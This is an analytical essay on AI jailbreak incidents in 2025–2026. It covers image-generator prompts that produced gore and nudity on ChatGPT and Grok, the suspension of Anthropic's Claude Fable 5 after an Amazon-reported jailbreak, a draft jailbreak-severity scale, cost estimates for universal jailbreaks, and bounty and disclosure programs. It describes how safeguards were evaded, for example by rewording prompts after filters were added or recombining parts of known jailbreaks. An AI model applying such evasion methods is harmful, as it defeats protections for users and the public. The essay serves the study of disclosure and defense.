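The only evidence that the first block happened is the researchers' impression. OpenAI had sent them only an automated message, and image generators' results vary between attempts, so a few failures in a row can look like a new safeguard. If the block was real, someone at OpenAI had probably acted on the report or noticed the prompt independently, without telling Mindgard.

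After the BBC's inquiry, OpenAI said it had investigated "this trend" and added safeguards "against this type of prompt". The BBC understood that OpenAI was also rolling out protections meant to make the model less likely to respond to such prompts with an image. Such safeguards can also block harmless versions of the joke, just as OpenAI's November 2023 update blocked harmless uses of known jailbreak prompts.

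Mindgard got around at least some of the new protections by changing the prompt again. A check on the finished image doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. OpenAI says it has such checks, but they evidently let Mindgard's images through.

The guidelines may make this kind of filtering harder because they allow gore in some artistic or historical contexts, so OpenAI can't block every picture of an injured person. A picture of a frightened woman who is tied up but clothed could come from a thriller. But when a user has asked for nothing violent, the developer has little reason to assume the image is acceptable. A classifier that compared the picture with the prompt could block unrequested gore and still allow it for someone illustrating a battle. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions already evaluate text answers together with their prompts.

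### The same prompt on Grok

In July, Mindgard told Axios that the prompt also worked on Grok, which had not refused much plainer requests in January. The researchers got images of nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction. They supplied a video showing that the prompt still worked the weekend before Axios published its report.

Axios reporters couldn't reproduce the result because Grok repeatedly refused the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. They could both be right if the prompt works only occasionally. If it worked once in 20 attempts, for example, someone who tried it ten times would have about a 60% chance of getting only refusals, while a researcher who tried it 100 times would almost certainly get at least one forbidden image. Even that low rate is a problem for a developer if the prompt is popular, because thousands of people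 may try it.

Grok's developer, which Axios calls SpaceXAI, didn't respond. Grok's terms of service warn users that they may encounter sexual or violent content if they use certain features or suggestive language. That warning hardly covers a prompt that never explicitly asks for such content. Grok's images looked more stylized than ChatGPT's, which Garraghan thought might be due to the training material. Garraghan also said the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people, but Axios doesn't describe a test of this on Grok.

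OpenAI's safeguards could not protect Grok's users, and the flaw evidently affected more than one model. A developer that learns of a prompt like this from a competitor's bad publicity could test its own system the same day.

### Known harmful text and popular trends

A list of known jailbreaks would have missed both templates. The request behind the homeless-man hoax contained no exploit, and many people learned it from videos, so it had no fixed wording for a developer to store. The joke prompt had a shared text, but that text belonged on a list of harmless prompts.

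The joke's popularity could have made Mindgard's variant harder to detect. If a developer trains a classifier on ordinary traffic, the training data may contain thousands of harmless copies of the joke. The classifier would then learn to treat this wording as safe and would probably pass a slightly different variant. Training the classifier further on its own labels would repeat the mistake.

OpenAI might have found the problem by testing the joke prompt as soon as it became popular. Researchers have used language models to turn one known jailbreak into a thousand imitations. A developer could do the same with a harmless prompt, generating slightly altered versions and checking the images they produce for gore and nudity. Testing 50 variants of each of 100 popular prompts, with 20 attempts per variant, would take 100,000 images. A large AI company could afford this, though 20 attempts would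 often miss a variant that fails only once in a hundred.

The company would also have to choose which prompts to test. It can see which ones arrive most often in its own traffic and learn from social media what people are trying to achieve with them. Most trends will be harmless, but testing them doesn't inconvenience users, unlike a filter that wrongly refuses their requests.

Testing the homeless-man template in this way would have produced thousands of convincing pictures of a man on a couch, none of which an image classifier should flag, so someone had to notice what people were doing with the pictures. TikTok hosted both the tutorials and the videos of frightened parents, so its staff could have seen the whole joke in one place. Police1 reports that some users also posted clips of police arriving at their doors.

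The Irish reports of October 3 came four days before the false report in St. Petersburg and five days before the hoax in North Bethesda. In that time, TikTok could have removed tutorials or added a warning to searches for them. Google and Snap could have enlarged the marks on edited photos of homes for a few weeks. These steps might have reached people who were about to copy the trick, most of whom probably did not want armed police to come to their parents' homes. They would not have stopped anyone who had already learned it.

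## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the scoring of jailbreaks, 2026

No company seems to have changed its image tool because of the homeless-man hoax, but in June 2026 one jailbreak led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for every user. Three days after the model's release, the US government had restricted access to it because Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards. Fable 5 returned on July 1. The government and Anthropic had disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and on July 2 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. A technique scores higher on that scale once people have shared it widely.

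### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. In the month before the release, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

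The order arrived on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

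On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to notify it of significant jailbreaks. OpenAI's next group of models also went through a government-mandated preview before their general release in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

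### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, gave the administration's view that Anthropic had refused to fix a serious flaw. CNAS similarly writes that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also writes that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, while Anthropic discusses only Amazon's report. Reports from several companies would help explain the officials' alarm.

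Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the order gave no details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had identified a few minor software vulnerabilities, all of them already known. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that recalling every model with a jailbreak like this would halt almost all new releases.

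On June 30 Anthropic disclosed something its first statement had left out: in one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. By then Anthropic had tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. A foreign national whom the order barred from using Fable 5 could apparently have got this help from a Chinese model.

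The comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous. It doesn't show whether the same technique could have produced more dangerous answers from Fable 5, a much more capable model than Haiku. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but outsiders can't check this without the report.

Anthropic showed a copy of it to one outside expert, Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who said the company wasn't paying her. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), she concluded that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests". Programmers and security staff ask models for similar help every day.

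The government's concern about the safeguards was still valid. Anthropic's list of tasks that Fable 5 should refuse includes developing exploits, so the model did something Anthropic meant to prevent, even if weaker models could do it too. On the public evidence, the flaw needed fixing but hardly justified suspending the model for all users.

### Whether the technique became public

The Amazon researchers reported the technique instead of posting it, and nobody seems to have published their prompts. Anthropic made the general idea public on June 12 in a one-sentence summary meant to show how ordinary it was. Moussouris's comments then gave readers a somewhat better idea of the prompts.

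There is no sign that a shared template caused the suspension. Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but the government's order followed the report from Amazon. The government reacted more strongly than any government had to the Grok requests, which millions of people had seen, even though only a few people knew about the technique in this case.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier while the model was offline. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no figure for variants of the technique, and in 2023 random typing errors were enough to make some of the prompts that OpenAI had blocked work again.

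The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the restrictions.

If the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could do everything in Amazon's report, so someone who repeats the technique may still get a similar answer, though from a model less capable of more harmful tasks.

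The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it had become more restrictive about code. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that a request for Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks ended up with Opus 4.8. Moussouris had warned about this problem, because a model that can't look for flaws in code is also worse at fixing them.

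### The safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers were already cautious before the Amazon report. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories and sets a different aim for each.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, exploits, flaws that other models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
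| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow |

A skill is "dual use" if both attackers and defenders need it. A classifier usually can't determine, for example, whether a system's owner has agreed to a break-in test.

As a safety margin, the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. Most of these are low-risk dual-use requests, and some are benign. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

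Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only answers from this margin, or sometimes slightly beyond it. The more serious categories are narrow harmful jailbreaks, such as one that unlocks a particular kind of malware, and universal jailbreaks. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 to be minor. That seems generous for Amazon's jailbreak, since exploit code belongs in the high-risk category, not the margin.

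Anthropic also said in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. CNAS reports that, according to the model's own documentation, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Both statements can be true if the institute's method did not work on enough kinds of task to count as universal. But a reader who saw only Anthropic's statement would probably underestimate what skilled testers had achieved.

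### How the severity scale works

Without a common measure, the two sides could disagree about how serious a jailbreak was without either having to say what would change its mind. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

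An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for help that would significantly speed up even an expert, with severe consequences.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
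- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Adding the scores is reasonable on a scale where each level stands for a multiple of the one below. Such scores behave roughly like logarithms, so adding them is roughly the same as multiplying the quantities they represent. Sharing a technique with ten times as many attackers should multiply the risk, so it should add a fixed amount to the score. If the capability gain is zero, however, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, just as multiplying by zero gives zero.

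Capability gain depends on when the jailbreak is assessed. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone find it before then would have scored high, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

### One technique, scored twice

A hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to find flaws that other tools miss in several kinds of software. It takes some skill to use. At first, only the researcher who found it and the model's developer know about it. Then somebody leaks it, and people copy it across public forums.

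A technique scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intermediate step for techniques that testers could find with standard effort. The table shows the effect using made-up points, with 0 for a confidential technique, 1 for the intermediate step and 2 for a public technique.

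| Axis | Confidential | Widely shared |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |

The leak raises the total by a third, although the technique is no more powerful. This moves the technique up a level only if the original total was close enough to the next boundary.

Sharing could raise the score further. If forum users turn the technique into a template that anyone can paste, ease of weaponization rises because a beginner no longer needs the skill the original took. If they also find that it works for other kinds of attack, breadth rises too.

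A template that produces only what common tutorials already teach adds no capability, so it would rate CJS-0 even if millions of people shared it. At the other end of the scale, one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior for many offensive tasks.

The jailbreak in Amazon's report, which took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, would probably also rate CJS-0, the lowest possible rating, because weaker models could do the same tasks in Anthropic's own tests. But an official who believed the technique could unlock more than Amazon had demonstrated would have given it a higher capability score. The scale would therefore not have ended the dispute, but it would have made clear to both sides that they needed to test whether the technique could unlock more.

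The discoverability rules also conflict when applied to Amazon's technique. The researchers kept it confidential, which would give it a score of 0. But the rules give the maximum score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and programmers could easily have made similar requests without thinking of them as a jailbreak.

### Raising a score, and harms the scale omits

Reviewers cannot lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for instance when a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, when the developer has no quick fix, or when attackers could combine it with another known weakness. The ban on lowering the level prevents a developer from using its own judgment to play down an embarrassing result, but the developer may still have chosen the scores used in the calculation. A new assessment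 can also produce a lower level after other tools have caught up, as in the Log4Shell example.

The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it can't rate a jailbreak for weapons questions or a template for undressing someone in a photo. It also excludes fraud that involves no malware. Extending it to sexual images would take more than new examples, because capability gain measures what an attacker could not do before, and a victim suffers the same harm even if ten other tools could have made the picture.

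Anthropic also leaves out techniques that reveal a model's system prompt, and notes that it publishes Claude's system prompts itself. Trim's use of a leaked Fable 5 prompt therefore seems less alarming than Cato Networks suggested.

### Criticism and rival scales

Resilient Cyber compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and Anthropic cites as a model. Security teams long used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores. Other systems now fill some of the gaps. One estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

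The CJS scale has a similar gap because discoverability measures whether attackers could get a technique, not whether they are using it. A public template gets the full score even if everybody ignores it. If hundreds of people use a template in a closed group, it might score low because the assessor doesn't know it exists. The developer could partly correct this by searching its own traffic.

Resilient Cyber also argues that the score should reflect where the model is running. The same jailbreak does far more damage when the model controls a company's servers than when it is a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter's other objection is that AI companies shouldn't own the scale that rates their products. It recommends an independent body such as OWASP, a security organization that is developing a broader scoring system for AI. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of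 that project, but the AI companies still have a conflict of interest.

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on June 26, before Anthropic announced its plan. Its "diffusion" axis is more useful for tracking templates than Anthropic's discoverability because it separates closed groups from public forums, and descriptions from prompts anyone can paste. The axis runs from a single expert team, to groups that share methods among themselves, to a technique published openly, and finally to a prompt published openly. The Amazon technique would fall just short of the top of this scale because Anthropic published a description but not the prompts.

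CNAS also proposes that government bodies reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies and judge its severity. This would have helped in June, when Anthropic ran the main comparison with other models itself. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to fix the flaws.

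### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

Gleave leads FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tries to measure how hard a model's safeguards are to break. It announced results for four models on July 29 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers split known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built software that recombines the parts. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models and estimated what an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. They defined this as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

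| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found, so probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found, so probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

The order of the models is more informative than the exact prices. FAR.AI ran a selection of attacks and held some back, and its main figures assume an attacker making little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from each failure could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, in six hours in April. A price of $14,000 would not deter a government or a successful criminal group.

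These costs also apply only to finding a jailbreak, and people who copy one from a forum pay nothing. Sharing had already lowered some of the search costs, because parts of the successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about 15 minutes.

The government had suspended Fable 5, one of the two models that best resisted jailbreaking. Potential damage matters as well as the price of a jailbreak, and Fable 5 could do more damage than a weaker model if someone got past its safeguards. But an attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak among those good enough for the job. Cheap jailbreaks of other models also complicate the CJS scale. If attackers can already get a certain kind of help from a jailbroken Grok, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 arguably adds no capability.

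Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds on newer models. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, but both show a large difference between companies.

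### The watch on reports, and the scale after July

Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple banks or a power grid, it promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also opened a program for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Monitoring reports allows a quick response to the jailbreaks people submit, but it won't uncover a template shared only among people who want to use it.

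Anthropic's draft was still unchanged in late November, and no company seems to have published a CJS rating for a newly reported jailbreak. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a similar system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, its version may win wider use than one company's draft, but the objection that developers would be grading their own products still applies.

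On December 5, a researcher complained that Anthropic was not answering emails about a jailbreak that still worked. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), the researcher had described several ways past Claude's safeguards in July, with collaborators from the CERT security team at the Software Engineering Institute. This is only the researcher's account, and Anthropic may consider the jailbreak minor. But with a published rating, the researcher would at least have known whether the company had assessed it.

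## Reporting a template or publishing it

The Amazon researchers who found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards reported it privately. Others post a working template for anyone to copy, or try to sell it, as Trim did with the attack tool that Infosecurity Magazine describes. The choice depends partly on how developers treat people who report. In 2026 Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for certain jailbreaks but required the finder to keep them secret, while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their reporting programs.

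### What Pliny posted and withheld

Within two days of Fable 5's launch on June 9, 2026, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the model was "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as chemistry and explosives, along with the model's alleged system prompt.

Anthropic replied that Pliny had overcome only the model's own refusals and had not jailbroken Fable 5's safety systems. Fable 5's strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model. Anthropic also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public. Some answers may have come from Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier blocks a request, and in that case the classifiers had worked.

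That is a narrow definition of a jailbreak. Refusal training is a safeguard too, so Pliny probably did jailbreak Fable 5 in the usual sense, though apparently without getting anything dangerous. Three weeks later, Anthropic's own draft severity scale included a level for jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new.

Pliny's post led Anthropic to examine the examples within days, but it also let everyone else read the alleged system prompt. On June 21, Trim advertised a tool that supposedly used a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Nobody has established that Trim took the prompt from Pliny's post, but Pliny's copy had been public for more than a week by then.

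In July, Pliny instead withheld a technique said to work on all major models. That kept imitators from copying it, but outsiders couldn't test the claim, and developers could learn little unless Pliny described the technique to them privately. Pliny also had no single place to report it, because each company sets its own reporting rules.

### The programs and their terms

| Channel | Who can use it | Payment | When the finder may publish |
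|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty for biological threats | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI's bounty for biological and similar risks | Accepted applicants | A bounty | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing on the timing |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | No program for jailbreaks | None | No agreed terms |

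Anthropic opened its jailbreak bounty to invited researchers in 2024. Anyone can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Accepted participants get free access to a test version of the latest model and a set of harmful biology questions. To earn the full bounty, they need a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed, accurate answers. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric, at its sole discretion.

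Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Anthropic may publish what they submit.

The program seems badly suited to one of its stated aims, which is to give people a central place to report jailbreaks that are already public. Someone who notices a dangerous template on a forum would have to apply, wait for acceptance and sign an NDA, and would earn nothing because the bounty is only for new jailbreaks.

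OpenAI's terms are similar. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS Research, quote them as placing "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA.

Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks, which it opened after the Fable 5 suspension, is much less restrictive. Researchers don't sign an NDA, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. They can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, but they aren't paid.

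Requiring researchers to agree with a company on when to publish works only if the company replies. In its bounty for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. When Anthropic finds flaws in other organizations' software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for less serious ones, unless it has a compelling security reason not to. A similar deadline for reports about its own models would prevent it from delaying publication by not replying.

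Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly because of outside pressure, not because these jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing supports this view, since the program followed the government's order. But Anthropic also has a reason to be stricter about biology, because nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon, while a company can repair its software after a cyberattack.

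### Companies that exclude jailbreaks

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI limit their programs to conventional security problems, such as stolen data or access to other users' accounts. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing one "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the reporting tools in its products instead.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The laboratory tests of rapid response support this claim, though Google's description fits jailbreaks that expose a basic weakness. Still, a slow repair is a poor reason to turn away a report, because the work can't start until someone at the company knows about the problem.

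The two authors also tried Google's tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form covers content that is illegal in the user's country, and Google warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee action. Neither tool has a place to describe a method, so a user can report one harmful answer but not the template that produced it, even though thousands of people might be pasting the same text.

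SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, as Mindgard did at first from OpenAI. Someone who reports a problem and hears nothing more can't tell whether the company has acted on it.

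### The argument for a shared disclosure system

In their August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies should adopt the software industry's disclosure practices. They reason that developers need outside testers because some jailbreaks always get through. Figures from 0DIN's jailbreak catalog fit this premise: in June 2026, 130 entries worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension interrupted the Fable 5 test, so 11 is probably too low, but even 11 is a lot for a model with unusually strong safeguards.

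The paper then assumes that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. This is true of a particular wording but less true of its variants, as Mindgard found with ChatGPT.

Next, they argue that reporting burdens researchers too much. Besides the NDAs, researchers face some legal risk, because trying to get harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies, and the usual promises not to pursue good-faith researchers may not cover jailbreaks. In the software industry, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, but could tell other affected companies in the meantime. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organization what is wrong with it. A Hacker News user interested in OpenAI's biology bounty wrote that an NDA was "a lot to ask". The objection is understandable,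 though a few comments can't show how many capable people stay away.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think companies have reasons to play down reports. A developer that boasts of surviving outside tests weakens that claim by admitting that a universal jailbreak worked, and at present it judges the evidence itself. They also quote legal scholars who say that a written record of a danger "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". As a sign that companies worry about this, they point out that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support.

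The liability argument is the weakest part of the essay. OpenAI's position on a bill doesn't show that anyone there ignored a report for legal reasons. Ignoring reports can also increase a company's legal risk, because an unanswered email would support a claim that the company responded slowly, like Virginia's claim against the companies behind Grok.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that people who can't report a jailbreak safely will publish it, sell it or keep quiet. Anthropic has also written that a lack of reporting channels that pay well could lead a malicious researcher to sell a jailbreak on a black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to accept reports all year, publish their grading rules, share data on jailbreaks and limit non-disclosure agreements to the full prompts and the harmful answers. In the longer run, they want an independent organization to grade reports,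 notify every affected developer, pay the finders and publish statistics on how long each company takes to fix a jailbreak.

### Imitators and hidden delays

Nobody in this debate defends publishing a powerful template immediately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that criminals could use one before the developer fixed the flaw. They would let researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms after a fix, or after a set period even without one.

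That deadline is harder to justify for jailbreaks than for ordinary software. If a researcher publishes a flaw in a mail server, the companies that run the server can install an update or disconnect it, but the people a published jailbreak might harm can do nothing, because only the developer can change the model. The main benefit of publishing a jailbreak is pressure on the developer, and a skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct the prompt from a general description.

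A template can still be dangerous after one company fixes its model, because a variant may get past the fix and the original may still work on another company's model.

But secrecy lets a company take months to fix a problem without outsiders knowing. If the jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, an NDA may prevent the researcher from warning that competitor. The paper describes the wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements as ambiguous on this point.

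Publishing each company's repair times would expose the slow ones without giving attackers a technique, and it is probably the easiest of the paper's proposals to defend. It would also make the public record fairer to developers. An NDA hides a report whether the company fixed the problem in two days or neglected it, so the public hears mostly from people whose reports went badly.

### Passing a jailbreak between companies

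In July 2023, academic researchers disclosed an attack that worked on several companies' chatbots. The New York Times (2023) quoted responses from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI's spokeswoman thanked the researchers for disclosing it. Informal disclosure like this depends on researchers knowing whom to contact, so several organizations have tried to set up a standard reporting channel.

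The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks. Outside researchers can't submit reports through it, and developers that aren't members don't receive its warnings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to disclose how much they use the agreement. There seem to be no public figures on its use.

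The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) also covers two jailbreaks, one that affected eight AI services and another that affected seven, each with almost the same wording across services. CERT/CC told the companies before it published a general description on April 25, 2025.

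| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement to CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | March 27 |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X | April 8 | 17 | None |

The record is good evidence that a third party can warn competing developers about the same jailbreak, but much weaker evidence that the warnings led to fixes. The CERT Coordination Center says various companies provided statements and changed their services, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement and doesn't say which companies made changes. DeepSeek promised to keep improving its protections but considered the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack", not a flaw in the system's architecture. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but Microsoft isn't on the list of companies notified.

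In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. It could spare a researcher from having to find the right contact at each company. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early project that depends on the developers' cooperation, and they mention no jailbreak reported through it.

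In June 2026, CNAS proposed giving the job to the US government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive and test reported jailbreaks, decide when the public could learn about them, and meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Government officials could put more pressure on a slow developer than CERT/CC can. But some researchers may not want to send their methods to an intelligence agency, and a Chinese developer might never hear about a jailbreak that affected its model.

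This central intake still appears to be a proposal. Anthropic's promise to notify the government covers only Anthropic, which decides for itself which jailbreaks are significant enough to report.

### A jailbreak that Anthropic called resolved

CERT/CC's 2025 record helps check the complaint that Anthropic left emails from the researcher David Kuszmar unanswered in late 2026. CERT/CC credits Kuszmar with reporting "Inception", the more widespread of the two jailbreaks.

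*How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), a July account of the research, describes flaws that affected nearly all major language models and calls for slower deployment and more transparency. According to iGuRu.gr, Kuszmar and collaborators found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Kuszmar reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, Kuszmar tried the Inception jailbreak again, and the same prompts still worked.

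CERT/CC notified Anthropic about Inception on March 6, 2025, and had received no statement from the company by the time it published. The later events are less well supported because they rest on Kuszmar's word. The July account came before the new test, and CERT/CC's record contains nothing about Anthropic marking the reports "resolved". If Kuszmar is right, the same text was still working more than a year and a half after Anthropic first heard about it.

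Anthropic may have considered the problem minor. CERT/CC rated both jailbreaks low severity on their own, and in June Anthropic had dismissed Pliny's examples because they contained only general information. "Resolved" could also mean that the company had closed the report, not blocked the prompts. But if Anthropic had decided not to fix the jailbreak, it could have told Kuszmar so.

Malinor makes a complaint similar to Kuszmar's. *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* describes 94 days without a response to a report of a universal jailbreak, which the researcher then published on GitHub. This is also one person's account, without independent confirmation of the jailbreak or the lack of response.

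Kuszmar was free to complain, but someone who had submitted Inception through Anthropic's biology bounty would have needed the company's permission to reveal that a "resolved" jailbreak still worked.
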